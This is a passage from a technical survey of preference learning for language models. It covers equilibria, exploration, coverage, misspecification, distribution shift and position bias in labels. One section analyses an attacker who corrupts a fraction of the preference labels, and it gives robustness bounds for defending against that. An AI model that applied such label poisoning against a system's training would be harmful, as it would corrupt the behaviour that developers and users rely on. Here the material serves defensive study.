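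Finding an approximate equilibrium takes far fewer labels, even when the labels are noisy and the preferences contain cycles. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* describes a standard approach in which two learners play the game against each other. Each samples a response, receives the label, and shifts probability towards responses that have done well. With n responses on one side and m on the other, the average of their play is within ε of an equilibrium after about (n + m)/ε² labels, with constant probability and ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 responses on each side and an ε of 0.1 in the margin, that is about 20,000 labels. Estimating every pair separately to the same accuracy took 12 million in the earlier calculation, although that figure includes the constants and a 95% guarantee.

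Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, show that in some two-by-two games about 1/ε samples, rather than 1/ε², are enough to find strategies whose payoff is within ε of the game's value. This result doesn't help with preference games, because their value is always zero. They prove a larger lower bound on the number of samples for the harder goal of finding strategies that no opponent can exploit.

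All of these methods treat the responses as a list, and the number of labels they need grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. They could work for 100 candidate answers to one prompt. For free text, the list would be far too long, so the learner has to generalise from some responses to others.

### A second policy that looks for errors

Ye and colleagues combine collection in rounds with a general class of preference models. Their online algorithm uses two policies, a main policy that plays the current best guess at the equilibrium and an "enhancer" that looks for opponents whose win rates are still uncertain. Each round has four steps:

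1. Fit P-hat by maximum likelihood to all the labels so far.
2. Compute the equilibrium of P-hat, including the KL penalty. This is the main policy.
3. Choose as the enhancer the policy whose win rate against the main policy is most uncertain.
4. Sample m prompts, draw one response to each from either policy, and collect new labels on these pairs.

For an opponent π′ of the main policy π, the uncertainty in step 3 is the largest value, over all models P in the class, of

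|P(π, π′) − P-hat(π, π′)| / √(λ + squared disagreement between P and P-hat on past batches),

where λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty is large if two models can nearly agree on the past comparisons and still disagree about this opponent.

In the three-response example, the enhancer finds the needed comparisons without anyone knowing in advance whether to compare c with a or with b. In world 1, a ties with b, a beats c 75% of the time, and c always beats b. Suppose the first labels compare only a with b, and P-hat wrongly predicts that b beats everything. Without the penalty, the main policy always answers b. The enhancer answers c because no label compares b with c yet, and the new labels show that c wins every time. After P-hat is refitted, the main policy may switch to a. The enhancer answers c again, and the new labels confirm that a is safe because it usually beats c.

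The guarantee replaces the coverage coefficient with the *eluder coefficient*, d, which limits how often new comparisons can be surprising. It is the largest total that the squared uncertainties can reach over a sequence of rounds, with each round contributing at most 1. If the number of rounds T is at least 2d, the average contribution per round is at most 1/2, so the enhancer's uncertainty was fairly low in at least one round. The enhancer was the opponent with the highest uncertainty, so in that round P-hat was about right for every opponent of the main policy. The main policy was an equilibrium under P-hat, so it must be close to an equilibrium under P*.

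The data therefore have to cover the *learned* policy against every opponent, and the algorithm can arrange this because it knows that policy. With batches of

m = 18 × T × log(2TF/δ) / ε²

comparisons, where F is the number of candidate models, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the main policy in at least one round has a loss of at most ε in the regularised game. The theorem doesn't identify the round, so the algorithm picks a policy with a validation set.

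If 20 rounds are enough, the theorem requires about 3 million comparisons per round, or 59 million in total, for a class of a million models, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of 0.05. With 100 responses whose win rates are unrelated, there are 4,950 pairs and each is new once, so d is at least 4,950 and the theorem requires at least 9,900 rounds. The result is more useful when the model class has a simple structure. For example, if margins are linear in a few unknown weights, d grows with the number of weights and only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

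Ye and colleagues can't compute the most uncertain opponent for a language model, so they approximate it by sampling four responses from the main policy, running a tournament among them, and using the winner as the enhancer's response. This keeps the enhancer close to the main policy, which their theory also allows, but it selects for quality rather than uncertainty.

In their 2024 experiments, an 8-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. They started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and ran three rounds, retraining both the preference model and the policy in each. The final policy beat the best policy trained on a fixed dataset 78% of the time, as judged by the same model that had supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares answers with its own, the win rates were 17.7% for online training, 9.4% for the fixed dataset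 and 4.6% for the starting model.

These gains are good evidence for collecting labels during training, but weak evidence about whether the second policy helps, because the experiments include no online version without it. The online method also had more labels, since finding the best of four responses takes three comparisons per prompt and the fixed dataset had only one.

### New labels and extra queries

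Papers call a method "online" both when annotators label new responses during training and when a fixed preference model scores them. Only the new labels add information about P*. If a beats b 51% of the time under P* but P-hat estimates 49%, querying P-hat again will still return 49%. Longer self-play, more candidates in Best-of-Nash and extra unlabelled responses in iterative χPO can bring a policy closer to the equilibrium of P-hat, but they can't reduce the error in P-hat.

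Extra queries can still help indirectly by keeping the policy where the learned model is accurate. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this for Bradley-Terry preferences in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compare *global coverage*, their name for all-policy coverage, with *local coverage*, which limits the density ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

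DPO needs global coverage because it enforces its KL penalty only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues construct a case where DPO fits the rewards well on the data but assigns some probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Conventional reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and measures the divergence on those samples. If the learned rewards are bounded, the policy's divergence from the reference policy has a known bound, and local coverage is enough.

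Local coverage can be almost as demanding as global coverage. Suppose the rarest response appears once in 10,000 reference answers, so the global coefficient is 10,000. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference can give that response about 15% of the time, so the local coefficient is around 1,500. With a divergence of 5, the local coefficient is about 6,000.

Song and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that enforces the KL penalty using unlabelled samples from the current policy, with no new preference labels. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model writing summaries, this version raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

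The argument carries over to general preferences in the regularised game, but not in the original game, where no penalty keeps the opponent near the reference policy.

Labels from a stronger language model fall between these cases. They can correct P-hat, but only towards that model's preferences. Ye and colleagues likewise took their labels from a preference model, so their 78% figure measures agreement with that model. AlpacaEval 2 is the more independent test.

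### Whether the current policy is enough

Exploring takes extra effort, and many developers instead sample both responses from the current policy and label them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why this can work well under Bradley-Terry preferences. Their theory applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. Training on the first batch of labels moves the policy towards the target, so the new policy covers the target better than the reference policy did. This makes the next batch more informative, and the same improvement repeats with each batch.

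Let C be the coverage coefficient, ε the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, and R a limit on the size of those parameters. In the worst case, learning from a fixed dataset takes about C/ε² comparisons. Online DPO takes about

R²/ε² or C × log(R/ε),

whichever is larger, ignoring constants and further logarithms. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,900 comparisons instead of 100,000. The first batch still has to contain about C comparisons, because a smaller one may not move the policy in the right direction. In language-model experiments, on-policy DPO also did better than training on a fixed dataset, with steady gains from round to round.

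Kim and colleagues also show how to avoid the dependence on C. They draw half of the samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they compute from the features before training starts. With this sampling, two rounds are enough. The fixed distribution comes from optimal experimental design, the theory of how to choose measurements so that the least accurate prediction is as accurate as possible.

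The same theory gives a better design for the earlier case, in which response b adds an example to a, c adds a source, and d adds both, with each addition changing the reward by a fixed amount. When a was compared with b and with c equally often, the coefficient for d against a was 4 on the log-odds scale. Comparing a with d and b with c equally often instead lowers the largest coefficient for any pair to 2. No design can do better, because the lowest achievable maximum equals the number of unknown weights, which is two here. This design doesn't require guessing the winner, unlike the designs for 100 unrelated responses.

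This part of the theory requires only that the margins be linear in the unknown weights, so it also works for cyclic preferences that meet this condition. In the earlier model with three features and three weights, some choice of pairs covers all 4,950 margins with a coefficient of 3. However, Kim and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry in their convergence theorems and don't extend the theorems to general preferences. In a preference game, sampling both responses from the current policy covers that policy against itself, but its duality gap depends on how it performs against other opponents.

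Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, do have a result for general preferences. In each round, they compare a response from the current regularised equilibrium with one from the reference policy, then refit and solve again. There is no policy that seeks out uncertainty. The total loss over T rounds is at most about

e^(2η) × d × log(FT/δ),

where η is on the scale for margins and d is a close relative of the eluder coefficient above. The average loss per round therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/T, whereas the guarantee of Ye and colleagues implies only 1/√T. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) cites this result as evidence that explicit optimism or pessimism is not always necessary.

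The proof relies on the penalty limiting density ratios, so ordinary sampling eventually tests every response that matters. But the resulting guarantee includes a factor of e^(2η), which is about 10⁴³ at η = 50. The slower guarantee of Ye and colleagues does not have this factor.

A weak penalty can make the equilibrium hard for on-policy methods to reach. Suppose one response beats all the others every time but appears only once in 485 million reference answers. At η = 50, the regularised equilibrium almost always gives this response, but a learner that starts from the reference policy is unlikely to generate it in its first hundred million samples. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for INPO, a method that updates the policy directly from comparisons of its own responses. In the game they construct, with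 η = 50, there is a 95% probability that every policy INPO produces in its first 900 million or so comparisons stays at least a fixed distance from equilibrium. This number of comparisons grows exponentially with η, and the bound is uninformative at η = 5.

The paper's method, ENPO, adds an explorer that searches for opponents in poorly covered parts of the game, and compares the explorer's responses with those of earlier policies. It also stabilises the updates with a training term that favours the learner's recent responses. Together, the explorer and the training term remove the exponential dependence without a separate preference model or an exact equilibrium solver. The proof assumes a finite class of policies that contains nearly every update the method might need.

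Which uncertainty the explorer targets also matters. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that even with scalar rewards, existing optimistic exploration methods tend to collect comparisons that leave the most important reward differences uncertain. In the worst case, these methods incur loss at a constant rate for exponentially many rounds. Li and Yan instead choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. In a preference game, the corresponding differences are the margins of possible opponents over the current policy, which Ye and colleagues' enhancer tests.

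For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the explorer's search with a surrogate that needs less computation. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this version beat the other methods they tested on several benchmarks with the same amount of computation. But a search over free text is limited by the responses it can propose, and neither the surrogate nor a tournament among four samples is likely to find a strong answer that the current policy almost never gives.

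## What must the data satisfy besides coverage?

Good coverage keeps the preference model's error from growing much outside the data distribution, but it does not limit the error on the data distribution itself. Hosseini and colleagues list an inaccurate preference model and poor coverage as separate obstacles, either of which rules out a good approximation. The coverage theorems remove the first obstacle by assuming that the model class contains the true preference function, that nobody has tampered with the labels, that prompts and annotators match those in use, and that the order of the two responses doesn't affect the label.

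### When no model in the class is right

With unlimited data, least squares settles on the model with the smallest average squared error under the data distribution. If the class contains the true model, that error is zero. Otherwise some residual error r² remains, and it grows under a change of distribution like any other error. For comparisons from a distribution ν, and however large the dataset,

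average squared error under ν ≤ C(ν) × r².

Suppose the reference policy answers a half the time, d 49% of the time and e 1%, and both responses in each comparison are drawn from it. In truth, a beats d 60% of the time, e beats a 90% of the time, and d and e tie. Every model in the class treats d and e as the same response, perhaps because they differ only in a detail the model can't detect, so each model must give a the same margin over both. The true margins are 0.2 over d and −0.8 over e. Because a is compared with d 49 times as often as with e, the best fit is 0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.18.

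The average squared error on the data is 0.0098. Comparisons of a with e make up 1% of the data, so their coefficient is 100, and the bound allows a squared error of 0.98 on them. The actual squared error is 0.96. The plug-in equilibrium always answers a, which loses to e 90% of the time, so the equilibrium's gap is 1.6 out of a possible 2.

The data already cover every pair here, and more of the same comparisons would change nothing. Pessimism doesn't help either, because every candidate model treats d and e alike. A different sampling distribution would produce a different wrong model. If the data compared a with d and e equally often, the fitted margin would be −0.3, and the plug-in equilibrium would put no probability on a.

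*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this kind of failure by the largest error, over all inputs, of the best model in the class. If this error is small, some model in the class is accurate on both the old and the new distribution, but least squares may not select it. In the example, a margin of −0.3 is off by 0.5 on both pairs. Because the second pair is rare, least squares instead selects 0.18, which is off by 0.02 on the first pair and 0.98 on the second.

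The smaller coefficients available for structured model classes don't apply to the residual, because they account only for errors that some model in the class could make. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) also warns that fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen neural network does not establish that the true rewards are linear in that network's features.

### Wrong labels

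Random mistakes are fairly harmless. If annotators pick the wrong response with probability 10% on every comparison, every margin shrinks to 0.8 of its true value. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number leaves the equilibrium where it was, so the cost is about 1.6 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. (With a KL penalty, the shrinkage acts like a 20% reduction in η.)

An attacker can do much more harm by choosing which labels to change. With 100 equally likely responses, a particular pair makes up one comparison in 5,000, so an attacker who controls just 0.02% of the labels can dictate that pair's result.

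*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* studies a strong version of this attacker. Each record compares two complete plays of a game and has one label for each player. The attacker reads the whole dataset and can rewrite up to a fraction φ < 1/2 of the records, changing the plays as well as the labels. The uncorrupted labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and rewards are linear in known features. The method fits the rewards with a corruption-resistant version of maximum likelihood, then chooses a joint policy pessimistically.

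Apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the gap is

- nearly proportional to φ under uniform coverage, where the compared plays differ in every direction of the feature space;
- proportional to √φ under unilateral coverage.

Ignoring constants, 1% corruption contributes 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% divides the first contribution by four but only halves the second.

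Accuracy is lower under unilateral coverage because a good fit establishes less about the reward parameters. Under uniform coverage, a good fit determines them to within an error roughly proportional to φ, which limits the error for every policy. Under unilateral coverage, the data may hardly vary in some directions, so the parameters stay uncertain there. The method can do no better than keep all parameters whose average log-likelihood on the records is within about φ of the best. Differences in log-likelihood grow with the square of the differences in prediction, so the predictions from these parameters may still differ by about √φ.

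Nobody has shown that √φ is unavoidable. The known lower bounds are linear in φ and assume uniform coverage. Both methods search over every joint policy, which isn't feasible. A third method, for a looser equilibrium in which players may coordinate, keeps the √φ and runs much faster. Because the payoffs are Bradley-Terry rewards, none of these bounds transfers directly to a game with general preferences as payoffs.

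### Hedging against a wrong preference model

A developer who doubts P-hat can look for a policy that does well under many preference models. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) considers every model whose KL divergence from P-hat, summed over all pairs, is at most a radius ρ. Changing a win rate from 52% to 48% adds 0.003 to this sum, while changing one from 80% to 20% adds 0.83. The method therefore hedges mainly against narrow majorities that might be noise.

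Ahmed and colleagues' policy has the best worst case over all opponents and all models within the radius, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. It is generally not the equilibrium of any single preference game. To find it, they solve a substitute game between four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference model, and a multiplier on the budget. After T rounds, the policy's worst case is within about 1/√T + ρ/(4τ) of the best possible, at the most favourable settings, where τ is the weight of the penalty. With the values from one of their experiments, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, the second term is 1, the whole range of a win rate. That term disappears under a further condition. Ahmed and colleagues say that their experiments do not verify the guarantees.

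That experiment used 60 three-response cycles, each with one narrow majority and two large ones. When the radius in training matched the radius in the test, the robust policy had a better worst case than the ordinary equilibrium on all 60, by 0.016 to 0.049 on average. But an overly cautious policy, trained for a radius of 0.4, never did better than the ordinary equilibrium when the test radius was 0.05. In a second experiment, language models from other families judged summaries by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They preferred the robust version 58–73% of the time in five of six comparisons and 49% in the sixth.

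Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, hedge against bad outcomes under a given preference model by replacing a response's average win rate with a risk measure, such as its average over the worst half of the opponent's responses. In the three-response cycle, a wins 60% of the time against an even mixture of b and c, but only 40% against the worse half, which is c. This is equivalent to letting an adversary reweight the opponent's responses, by a factor of at most two in this example. The adversary can also reweight prompts or groups of annotators. Reweighting annotator groups guards against all the preference models that different mixtures of the groups would produce.

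With a KL penalty, this game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. But the penalty changes the game, so this equilibrium can have a positive duality gap in the original game even when P-hat is exact. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the learned equilibrium approaches the true risk-adjusted one at a rate of 1/n. Their theorem doesn't include a coverage coefficient, but it can't hold for a dataset that omits a response, so the proof must rely on an assumption about how often each pair occurs.

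In their experiments on a safety dataset, an answer won only if the judge preferred it and it was also safer. On the hardest eighth of 100 random prompts, only a dozen or so, the best risk-sensitive version won 37.1% of the time, against 27.1% for the same method without the risk measure. Averaged over four types of prompt, that version improved the result on the hardest quarter by 5.0 points, and the four other risk-sensitive versions improved it by 0.2 to 2.0 points.

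**Robustness limits the damage from missing comparisons, but it does not replace coverage.** In the earlier example, the data compare only a with b, and c always beats either b or a. If P-hat is 50% for the missing pairs, ρ must be at least 0.82 for the set to contain both worlds. But a ρ of 0.69 is already enough to turn the well-measured tie between a and b into certain victory for one of them, because ρ limits errors equally on a pair with 10,000 comparisons and a pair with none. The pessimistic algorithms avoid this by using sets that weight each pair by its number of comparisons. Even with these sets, the earlier lower bound of 1/3 on the gap holds.

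### Different prompts

The duality gap is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts people send. Let W be the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in use and its probability in training. No prompt has a negative gap, so

gap in use ≤ W × gap on the training prompts.

If coding questions make up 10% of the training prompts and 40% of the prompts in use, W is 4. A policy with a gap of 0.5 on coding and zero on everything else has an average gap of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, exactly four times as large.

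W multiplies the coverage coefficient in bounds that start from the preference model's squared error, because the density ratio for a prompt and pair together is the prompt's ratio times the pair's ratio. The bound for the plug-in equilibrium grows with the square root of the coefficient, so it doubles in this example. The 1/n bounds for the regularised game are proportional to the coefficient, so they quadruple. If some type of prompt never appears in training, W is infinite and none of these bounds applies.

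More data can compensate for a finite W if the model class is correct. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) notes that, in regression, a correctly specified model trained on the old distribution still converges to the right answer on the new one, whereas a misspecified model's best fit depends on the distribution. Shimodaira proposed the standard remedy in 2000, which is to weight each training example by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. Coding comparisons would then get a weight of four and the others a weight of two-thirds. These uneven weights would make the estimates as noisy as if the dataset were half its size.

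### Different annotators

A change of annotators is more serious, because it changes P* itself. Suppose one group of annotators prefers a to b 90% of the time, a to c 60% and c to b 80%, while a second group has these preferences 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The true preferences P* are the average of the two groups' preferences, weighted by the groups' shares.

| Share of first group | a beats b | a beats c | c beats b | Equilibrium policy | Gap of always a | Gap of always c |
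|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 83% | 57% | 76% | always a | 0 | 0.28 |
| **50%** | 55% | 45% | 60% | always c | 0.20 | 0 |
| **10%** | 27% | 33% | 44% | always b | 0.92 | 0.24 |

A developer who collects labels from the first mixture and estimates every pair perfectly will compute an equilibrium that always answers a. If the users resemble the third mixture, they will prefer b to a 73% of the time. More comparisons by the same annotators would not correct this, because they would still come from the first mixture. Small changes in the mixture do limited harm. Moving five percentage points from one group to the other changes each margin by at most 0.1, so the old equilibrium has a gap of at most 0.2 in the new game.

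If the records identify each annotator's group, the developer can fit the groups separately and combine them in the proportions expected in use. Without that information, the developer can only hedge, for example by always answering c, for which the gap in the table never exceeds 0.28.

Ahmed and colleagues tested hedging of this kind on 8,000 film-review openings, each with eight possible continuations. Three scoring rules simulated annotators who like detail, brevity or balance, and training used an equal mixture of the three. The robust policy beat the ordinary equilibrium policy at least half the time under 77–99% of other mixtures, depending on the settings. The smallest training radius worked best. This measure counts a 51% win rate the same as a 90% one, so it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

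### The order of the responses

Annotators may favour a response because of its position, an effect that *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) traces back to a 1969 paper by Day. If appearing first raises any response's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the probability that a wins when shown first and the probability that b wins when shown first add up to 110%. A payoff table built from these numbers is not skew-symmetric, and each response has a margin of 0.1 over itself. Many of the proofs above depend on that margin being zero.

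An order effect of the same size for every pair adds a constant to every payoff, which changes the game's value but not its equilibrium, while an effect that varies between pairs can change the equilibrium too. But if the order depends on where a response came from, even a constant effect is harmful. If a beats b 47% of the time but is always shown first, the labels show it winning 52% of the time. A preference model that is skew-symmetric by construction will give 52% for a and 48% for b, so its symmetry is not evidence that the labels are unbiased.

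Showing each pair in both orders equally often corrects the labels. Let p₁ be the probability that a wins when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. Then a wins with probability (p₁ + p₂)/2 and b with probability ((1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂))/2. These add up to one, whatever the size of the order effect and however it varies between pairs. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* applies the same idea to search engines by randomly swapping neighbouring results, so that position affects both equally. It records a preference when a user clicks the lower result.

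The preference model can also acquire a position bias. The usual training loss takes the preferred response as the first input, so a model could fit the data perfectly by always predicting that the first response wins. To prevent this, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) randomises the order during training. After training, the analyst can query the model in both orders and average, which restores skew symmetry exactly. This takes two model calls per pair, so *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) proposes estimating a single correction for position instead, to reduce computation.

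Pessimistic methods need the same consistency in their confidence intervals. As *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, an upper limit on one response's win probability implies a lower limit on the other's. But averaging the model's predictions can't remove a bias already in the labels. If annotators always saw one source's responses first, the effect of position is indistinguishable from a real preference for that source.
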